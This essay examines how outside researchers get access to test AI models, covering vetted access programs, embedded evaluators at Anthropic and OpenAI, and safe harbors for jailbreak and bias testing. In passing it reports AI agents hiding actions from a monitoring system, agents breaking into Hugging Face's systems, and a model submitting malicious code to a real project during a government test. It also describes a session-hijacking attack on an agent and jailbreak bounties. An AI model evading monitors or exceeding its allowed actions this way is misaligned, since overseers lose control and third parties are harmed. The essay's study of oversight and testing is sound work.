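The cases do support Anthropic's narrower claim that a filter can't reliably detect a user's intent from technical questions. Anthropic concludes that it can offer advanced biology safely only to approved users. But one of its own examples shows that approval has limits too. Thousands of scientists worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, and most of them thought their research was basic or defensive. They could have described their purpose honestly on an application and still been helping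 to build a weapon.

### How sure a company needs to be

Suppose 500 researchers and 5,000 abusers send a company suspicious prompts. The company offers looser filters to anyone who claims to be a researcher. All 500 researchers apply, and so do 1,000 of the abusers, so two-thirds of the applicants are lying. Suppose a check of identity and background then passes 95 percent of the researchers and 5 percent of the impostors. The company approves 475 researchers and 50 abusers, so about one in ten approved users is an abuser.

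How accurate vetting needs to be depends on what approval unlocks. If each real researcher's work is worth *b* and each abuser causes *h* in damage, the program does more good than harm as long as abusers make up less than *b*/(*b* + *h*) of the people approved. If *b* and *h* are both $10,000, the limit is half. If *h* is $100 million instead, the limit is about 1 in 10,000.

The same check could therefore be stricter than necessary for someone testing advice to tenants and far too weak for someone asking about viruses. The companies' case is strong for biology and hacking but much weaker for most bias research, where an impostor who passes the check gains little except some offensive text.

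### How OpenAI approves security researchers

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI now calls Daybreak, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April the company expanded it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to SecurityBrief. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* adds that existing members could apply for higher tiers by further proving that they worked in cyber defense.

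Individual applicants must be at least 18. Applicants may have to describe their organization, its security skills and the defensive work they want to do. OpenAI also considers the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which probably favors an established security team over a student.

Individuals also have to verify their identity and protect their account with a secure sign-in method, such as a physical security key. The extra protection makes sense because anyone who takes over an approved account also gets its looser filters.

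In spring 2026, AlgeriaTech described three tiers of access to OpenAI's models. In the lowest, anyone could use GPT-5.5 with the ordinary filters. In the middle tier, verified defenders got looser filters for defensive work after OpenAI reviewed their credentials and plans. SecurityBrief reported that users at the highest levels could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained for defensive security with fewer restrictions on some tasks.

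Approval for defensive work doesn't give anyone the right to attack a stranger's network, and OpenAI did not design the program for testing answers about self-harm or race. Approval also isn't permanent. OpenAI bases access partly on how people use its models, so it has to keep monitoring users after approving them. Individuals who already had access had to meet the new security requirements by October 1, 2026 or lose it.

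Three users, a small number in a program with thousands of members, reported losing access in August 2026, before that deadline. One described a technical fault and a failed new check. If that account is accurate, OpenAI made the user prove their eligibility again because of its own error. A researcher who needs looser filters for a six-month study can't count on keeping them for the whole study.

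### Anthropic's programs and general research access

Anthropic's usage policy names similar programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a program, developed with the US government, that gives scientists access to the advanced biology abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic expected to open enrollment soon. A chemist testing whether Claude refuses too many legitimate questions might qualify, but a sociologist testing whether it stereotypes people by profession would have no obvious reason to apply.

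Both companies have also given academics free API credits. The credits help researchers who can't afford prompts, but they don't loosen any filters.

Anthropic has tried another approach for research on how people use Claude. It gave teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, results from about 250,000 conversations each. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that the teams received only aggregate figures, not the conversations themselves, and had about 60 days to analyze the figures. Researchers couldn't get this kind of evidence by creating fake accounts, however many they made. But the teams couldn't use it to learn how Claude would have answered questions that nobody in the sample had asked.

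### Evaluators inside the companies

A few outsiders have recently gained much deeper access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compared what companies offered. For Anthropic, it listed a single researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who had received employee-level access. For OpenAI, it listed a service that any customer could use to train the company's models further.

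In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company computers and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessors have. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so the company lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the models' architecture remain off limits.

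The right to publish was the hardest part to negotiate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said that account didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. By October 15 Anthropic had given up any veto over METR's findings.

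In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes them as pilots. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results.

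The terms differ considerably between evaluators. The table draws on the companies' announcements, two news reports (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*), and Apollo's terms as commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

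| Evaluator | Subject | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own findings. Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can publicly criticize the cuts. |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | The system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents | A broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. |
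| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions. |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Misbehavior in one large training run | Its own findings, except for confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Its findings, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
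| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can also ask its four assessors to delay publication. Under an additional restriction, Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo might establish this from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

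### Tests with the safeguards off

Government testers have a different kind of privileged access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The American center got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. The testers then combined them with a trick that misled the AI, and could take over the user's session about half the time. An outsider who tried this without permission might well have lost the account before discovering that the combination worked.

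The UK institute has tested models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which shows what someone could do after getting past every filter. In December 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although nobody was defending the network. With the filters on, the result would have depended largely on how much they blocked.

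This kind of testing can also go wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had internet access, submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests. The institute says no harm resulted. If government specialists can have such an accident, companies have good reason not to give models without safeguards to everyone affiliated with a university.

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model because those safeguards would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Independent testers have been asking companies to relax safeguards for their tests too.

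### Objections to the programs

Critics' most basic complaint is that companies choose their own evaluators. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't choose its examiners. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

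Invited evaluators can find serious problems. When OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access, they found several new weaknesses in its monitoring, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards. But the public had to rely on a short summary of a 61-page report without knowing what OpenAI had removed. METR's later terms at Anthropic are a clear improvement because readers can at least learn that METR disagrees with a cut.

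OpenAI's program has drawn more criticism, partly because its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual team members as well. The criticism seems fair given Altman's promise, though the access is still substantial compared with what outsiders could see a year earlier.

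There are also very few places. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Three outside researchers had a similar problem at OpenAI in the summer, when they investigated how its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

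Each place a company adds to a vetted access program increases the risk of a leak. That risk is a real constraint on access to training data and unreleased models, but it is a poor explanation for the shortage of places for people who only need a slightly looser filter on a public chatbot.

Applicants may also wait a long time or never learn why a company turned them down. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their models and got no answer. A company can set a deadline for its decision and say whether the problem was the applicant's identity, the proposed work or a lack of capacity, even if it argues that more detailed reasons would help impostors write better applications.

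These programs' biggest gap is in research on bias and consumer harm. OpenAI's four assessors will study alignment and safeguards, and Anthropic's named programs cover security and biology. People who test for bias and consumer harm have fewer ways to get permission, even though they pose less danger than most of the people the programs admit. The companies could reasonably reply that they have put their limited places where a failure would be worst, and that many bias tests need no special access. But some do, such as hate speech tests that keep triggering a filter.

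### What approved testers can and can't measure

Approved access works best when the question is about the model itself. In the earlier example, 14 of 1,000 prompts were known to have produced harmful answers and 300 were blocked, so the model's own harmful-answer rate could be anywhere from 1.4 to 31.4 percent. An approved tester could send the 300 blocked prompts to the same model with the filter off, without rewording them or risking an account ban. If 90 of the answers were harmful, the total would be 104 and the rate 10.4 percent.

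Evaluators inside a company can answer questions that bypassing access restrictions would not help answer, such as whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people. They can also check whether the company fixed a fault or only blocked the prompts that revealed it.

An account with relaxed restrictions can't show what the public gets. An approved security researcher who wanted to measure how often the filters block an ordinary programmer would also need a standard account, and would risk being banned from it like any other user.

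Comparisons between companies are difficult for a similar reason. Suppose one company switches off its filters for a tester, another only loosens them and a third rejects the application. The tester would have either three results that measure different things or only two results. A newspaper is also unlikely to get approval from a company that doesn't want to be investigated.

The programs also offer little to a tester who wants to know what a chatbot tells a user registered as 14. OpenAI's security program admits only adults, and the evaluators haven't listed child accounts among the subjects they plan to study. If the company supplied test accounts, researchers could study the version for teenagers without lying about a birth date. Someone would still have to compare those accounts with ones the company didn't know were tests, to check that real teenagers got the same protection.

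## Safe harbors against lawsuits and bans

A tester outside the vetted access programs may still want assurance that the company won't sue them or close their account. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer anyone who tests in good faith a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue, and a technical safe harbor, which is a promise not to penalize the tester's account. Companies have since adopted parts of the legal safe harbor and almost none of the technical one.

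### What each side would promise

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would treat good-faith testing as authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and give up any claim that the tester had illegally circumvented its protections. It would also waive the terms of service that forbid the test. If someone else sued the tester, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith, but this would help only a little. For example, if a chatbot falsely accused a real person of a crime and the tester published the answer, that person could still sue for defamation.

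The promise would cover only civil claims, because a company can't prevent a criminal prosecution. For tests that might produce illegal material, Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to write clear guidelines and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors.

The technical safe harbor is worded more softly. A company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts that researchers use in good faith, and would restore a penalized account if the research turned out to be honest. It would also promise not to restrict a study because the results might hurt the company. The softer wording is realistic, since software can close an account before anyone at the company knows whose it is. In their post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, members of the group count rate limits among the penalties that this safe harbor should address. Relief from rate limits is harder to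 grant, because the limits also keep the service running for other users.

Both safe harbors would cover testing for every kind of output the company's usage policy forbids, so a test for hate speech would get the same protection as a search for a security flaw.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company listed and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. A tester who found someone else's private data would have to stop, report it and delete every copy.

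These duties come from computer security and fit some AI tests badly. A security flaw is often a single mistake that an engineer can fix within 90 days, and keeping it secret protects users until then. If a chatbot gives Polish tenants worse advice than English ones, there may be no quick fix, and keeping the problem secret only prevents the tenants from learning about it.

### Who decides what counts as good faith

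In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was that companies give up this discretion. Otherwise a company could respond to an embarrassing audit by accusing the auditor of bad faith.

They wanted protection to depend on whether the researcher had followed published rules and could, if necessary, justify the work in court. A court is independent, but many researchers fear going to court. For security research, HackerOne's guide to its safe harbors suggests a cheaper process, in which the company and the researcher should try to agree and, if they can't, look to common best practices. But it doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute if they disagree about those too.

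### Approval before a test or review after a ban

Longpre and colleagues describe two ways to protect accounts. In the first, companies would let universities, nonprofits or government bodies decide which researchers to approve. Each organization would get its own API keys, give access to researchers it trusted and answer for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Longpre and colleagues suggested a trial with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program through which companies already give researchers free credits.

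Companies would then no longer choose the researchers, which matters because they have reason to prefer friendly ones. This would also spread the work of checking applications. But a university held responsible for misuse may turn down risky projects to protect its other researchers' access, and a freelance journalist may have no organization to apply to. Longpre and colleagues themselves warn that a company could limit the scheme by accepting only a few partners. API keys also don't help someone who needs to test the chat page from an ordinary account.

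The second way is to review bans afterwards. A company would publish its criteria, answer within a fixed time and give reasons, and ideally outsiders would check its decisions. Longpre and colleagues offer this as an alternative for companies that don't want to share control over access.

Anthropic alone received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026, so no outside panel could read them all. But if one appeal in 1,000 came from a researcher, the panel would have only about 15 cases a week. Those 15 would be hard to find, because other banned users would soon learn to call themselves researchers. A researcher could file a dated test plan with a university before starting, and the panel could then compare the plan with the prompts that led to the ban.

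The speed of the review also matters. If a ban interrupts a 30-day test and the review takes six weeks, the company may have changed the model by the time the researcher gets the account back.

### From protecting testers to handling their reports

A later paper by Longpre, Kevin Klyman, Ruth Appel and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), is mainly about what happens after a tester finds a flaw. It proposes that researchers use a standard form to report flaws in AI systems and follow common rules while testing. Companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and protect the people who send them. A shared body would pass each report to everyone it affects, since a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. Testers now have to do this themselves. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, Anthropic asks researchers to send a separate report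 to every affected organization.

A standard form would also help companies reproduce what testers see. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says the company received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the program's first year, and about one in six led to a fix. Google's staff sometimes couldn't tell whether a report was wrong or described something that happened once in a hundred tries.

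If a failure occurs in 1 percent of tries, an engineer who repeats the prompt ten times has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it. If the report gives the number of attempts and the exact version of the model, the engineer can judge how long to keep trying.

### OpenAI's extension

The legal protection that OpenAI extended in early 2024 covered "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research".

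By November 2025, OpenAI's wording was broader. In its terms for people who report bugs, it promised safe harbor for "model issues research" that follows its rules, and it did not require researchers to be academics. Its examples of model issues include jailbreaks and getting the model to explain how to do bad things.

OpenAI's terms are easy to misread because OpenAI also calls model safety issues "strictly out of scope". This means that it won't pay for them through its bug bounty, which it explains by saying that they are rarely separate bugs that someone can fix directly. The safe harbor can still protect people who test for them.

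OpenAI's research rules take precedence over its other terms if they conflict. Researchers may use only their own accounts and must keep the details of a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI authorizes their release. OpenAI aims to authorize release within 90 days but doesn't commit to that deadline.

In March 2026, OpenAI added a bounty for some harms that aren't ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It rewards people who show, for example, that text planted by an attacker can make a user's AI agent leak private information at least half the time. It also rewards people who find ways to evade account bans, but it doesn't give a banned auditor permission to return and finish a study.

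### HackerOne's framework

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced a ready-made safe harbor that any of its customers can adopt for their own AI systems. CyberScoop describes it as an attempt to give AI researchers protections like those the Justice Department's 2022 policy gave security researchers.

HackerOne's definition of good-faith research includes tests for an "unintended outcome", so testing for biased answers counts even if it reveals no security flaw. A company that adopts HackerOne's statement exempts such research from terms that conflict with it "on a limited basis". It also promises not to sue or report the tester, even for bypassing technical protections.

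The statement contains no promise about accounts. A tester could argue that a company can't ban them for breaking terms it has waived. But the software that flags accounts doesn't check who has a waiver, and the company may have other grounds for closing an account.

The protection also applies to research "reported to us while this program is active". Someone who tests a chatbot for bias and finds none may see nothing to report, but would need to send the results anyway to meet this condition.

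HackerOne's customers have to opt in to its AI safe harbor, while its older safe harbor for security research is on by default in new programs. Adopting the AI safe harbor doesn't add any products to the list that researchers may test, so a company could display the AI badge and still leave its chatbot off the list. Once a company adopts it, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off.

Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the AI safe harbor field is empty in HackerOne's May 2026 record of Anthropic's bounty program. This suggests that Anthropic hadn't adopted the safe harbor by then.

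### What the other companies protect

Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for security flaws under its rules, but it excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of answers. The promise doesn't cover jailbreaks, though Anthropic asks people to email it about them. It normally presumes that people who follow its rules are acting in good faith, but it makes the final decision. If Anthropic changes its policy, the old version still applies to flaws that researchers have already disclosed, but a researcher halfway through a six-month study who has disclosed nothing doesn't have that guarantee.

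In the *Terms & conditions* for its bounty program, Meta treats security research as authorized under the CFAA, waives conflicting terms and promises not to sue, but it decides "in its sole discretion" whether the researcher complied. The program covers the Meta AI chatbot, but for language models Meta asks for privacy and security problems, such as ways to extract training data. Someone who gets the chatbot to repeat a private phone number from that data may therefore be protected, while someone who gets it to insult an ethnic group probably isn't.

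Google's terms, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, forbid jailbreaking "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs". But the AI bounty program that Google launched in October 2025 excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google has given sensible reasons for not paying for jailbreaks, but they don't justify withholding legal protection. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, it is hard to tell whether two people have found the same one, and there may be infinitely many.

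Google's generative AI policy has an exception for scientific work. Google has explained that this exception allows journalists and academics to report problems through the feedback buttons in its products, which does not amount to a promise that they may look for problems. In 2024, Google also planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks.

The table compares the published policies, including SpaceXSI's for Grok, with the 2024 proposal.

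| Policy | Covers failures that aren't security flaws | Waives conflicting terms | Protects the account | Who judges good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes, with reasonable efforts | Not the company alone |
| HackerOne's AI statement | Yes | Yes, on a limited basis | No express promise | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, if they conflict with its research rules | No express promise | No outside judge |
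| Anthropic | Only in programs that require approval | No | No | Anthropic |
| Google | Only by exception | Only by exception | No | Google |
| Meta | No | For security research only | No | Meta |
| SpaceXSI | Only with written consent | Only with written consent | Depends on the consent | SpaceXSI |

In February 2025, Stanford HAI found no major developer that offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection. OpenAI now comes closest, but outside evaluators can still lose their accounts.

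### What public rules add

On paper, the European Union offers some evaluators more than any of these companies do. Developers can voluntarily sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to give a number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators meet conditions much like those in the 2024 proposal. Technical retaliation presumably includes bans. A company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days.

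OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all.

The code's protection is strong but narrow. The chapter covers very large risks, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation, so most bias research falls outside it. Companies also set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so a researcher who opens an account and starts testing can't count on the protection. Because companies make these commitments to the European Commission, an evaluator who loses an account can complain but may have no right to sue.

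*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that the US Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had done nothing similar for AI safety research. No federal law seems to have filled that gap since. The laws and bills that sound most relevant are about whistleblowers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced the same year, would also protect people who work for AI companies. Neither covers outside researchers, such as a professor with a ChatGPT subscription.

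Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters. Auditors' contracts give them permission for the agreed work, but the accord does nothing for a journalist whom the company hasn't hired.

### Three tests under these rules

The table shows what protection three researchers would likely have. Unless the table says otherwise, they start without asking the company. The first opens 40 accounts under invented Polish and English names to compare advice on rent disputes. The second registers as a 14-year-old and asks about self-harm. The third tries to get information about biological weapons past a filter.

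| Rules | 40 invented users | Posing as a 14-year-old | Weapons information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lawsuit, probably | Lawsuit, probably | Lawsuit, probably; in effect both for accepted bounty testers |
| A company using HackerOne's AI statement | Lawsuit | Lawsuit | Lawsuit, if the tester took care to avoid harm |
| Anthropic | Neither | Neither | Neither; in effect both for accepted bounty testers |
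| Google | Neither | Neither | Neither, unless Google makes an exception |
| Meta | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| SpaceXSI | Neither without written consent | Neither without written consent | Neither without written consent |
| EU code | Probably neither | Probably neither | Both, for evaluators the company accepts |

"Neither" doesn't mean that a lawsuit is likely or would succeed, only that the company hasn't promised not to bring one.

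OpenAI's promise covers problems with a chatbot's answers, which should include bias even though OpenAI's examples don't mention it. The names of the 40 invented users are less clearly protected. OpenAI's research rules override its other terms only if the two conflict, and they don't mention invented identities, so OpenAI could argue that researchers must still register accurately. A company that had adopted HackerOne's statement would find this harder to argue, because it would have waived any relevant restriction that could interfere with the research.

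Even with both promises, fraud-detection software could close all 40 accounts in one afternoon. If the company later restored only 25 of them, the Polish and English groups might no longer be comparable.

Google's exception for scientific work would do little for researchers who use fake accounts, because it applies to the generative AI policy, while the ban on fake accounts is in the general terms. Meta tells researchers to use test accounts, but only when they are looking for security bugs.

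When a researcher poses as a 14-year-old, the false birth date raises the same question as the invented names, and the researcher also has to show that the test avoids harm. It helps that no real child sees the answers. But in September 2025 OpenAI said that if a user under 18 expressed suicidal thoughts, it would try to contact the user's parents, or the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and the danger was imminent. A convincing test could therefore lead police to search for a child who doesn't exist.

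The researcher could avoid this by warning OpenAI beforehand, but OpenAI would then know which account to treat carefully. It may be better to ask about methods and warning signs without claiming to be in immediate danger, although the test then can't measure how the chatbot responds to an emergency.

Claude is officially for adults only, so this researcher would mostly be testing whether Anthropic notices a child's account. Many teenagers also use companion apps from smaller companies. A promise from OpenAI wouldn't bind those companies, even if their apps ran on OpenAI models.

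OpenAI's promise not to sue seems to cover even the weapons test, since its list of model issues includes bypassing safety measures. The tester's account could still be banned, because companies look hardest for this kind of request. Google, for instance, uses both software and human reviewers to detect attempts to get around its protections.

Researchers who apply first can get much better protection. OpenAI runs a bounty for biological risks and asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted testers free access to a copy of the newest model with the same filters the public faces. Anthropic gives them a set of harmful biology questions and pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on a wide range of such questions. The company would find it hard to justify suing or banning testers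 for bypasses it had requested, as long as they stayed within the program.

But testers accepted to either program have to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's testers can't describe a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the problem, and can't reveal details about the filters. Secrecy is reasonable for a weapon recipe, but these terms also prevent a tester who found the filters generally poor from telling the public. By contrast, the motto of Google's own bounty programs is "we buy bugs, not silence". Both nondisclosure programs also cover only biology, so a researcher couldn't use them to test the filters for bomb-making instructions.

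### Would safe harbors protect abusers?

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor protects testers based on their conduct, so people who want weapons recipes or stolen data cannot gain protection just by calling themselves researchers. Protection depends on whether a later investigation finds that the tester followed the rules, reported the flaw and avoided harm. Someone who extracts a weapons recipe and sells it does not meet those conditions and can still be sued, and the safe harbor does not change criminal law.

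This is a good answer for lawsuits, which come after the event, so the company loses nothing by waiting for the facts. A promise not to sue good-faith researchers also gives many serious abusers very little, because they already hide their identity or live in countries where an American company would struggle to sue them.

Reviewing a researcher's conduct afterward works much less well for account bans than for lawsuits, because a company has to decide whether to block an account while prompts are still arriving. If a review takes ten days and the account stays open at 200 prompts a day, someone posing as a researcher can send another 2,000 prompts. Closing the account during the review prevents this but interrupts an honest researcher's study. That interruption is probably worth it when the prompts are about viruses, but not when they are about rent.

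An abuser could also follow all the visible rules, promptly reporting how they got dangerous instructions out of a chatbot while keeping a copy of the instructions. HackerOne's definition requires researchers to use what they learn primarily to improve safety, but nobody can check what someone does with a saved file. A later finding of bad faith would allow the company to sue, but suing wouldn't get the instructions back.

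Even an honest researcher can do damage by publishing a jailbreak. After 90 days of confidentiality, the company may have blocked the exact prompts in the report but not close variations, and Google doubts that anyone can fully eliminate jailbreaks. If the jailbreak produces weapons information, the researcher may have to publish the success rate and leave out the method. Other researchers then can't repeat the test without asking the researcher or the company for the details.
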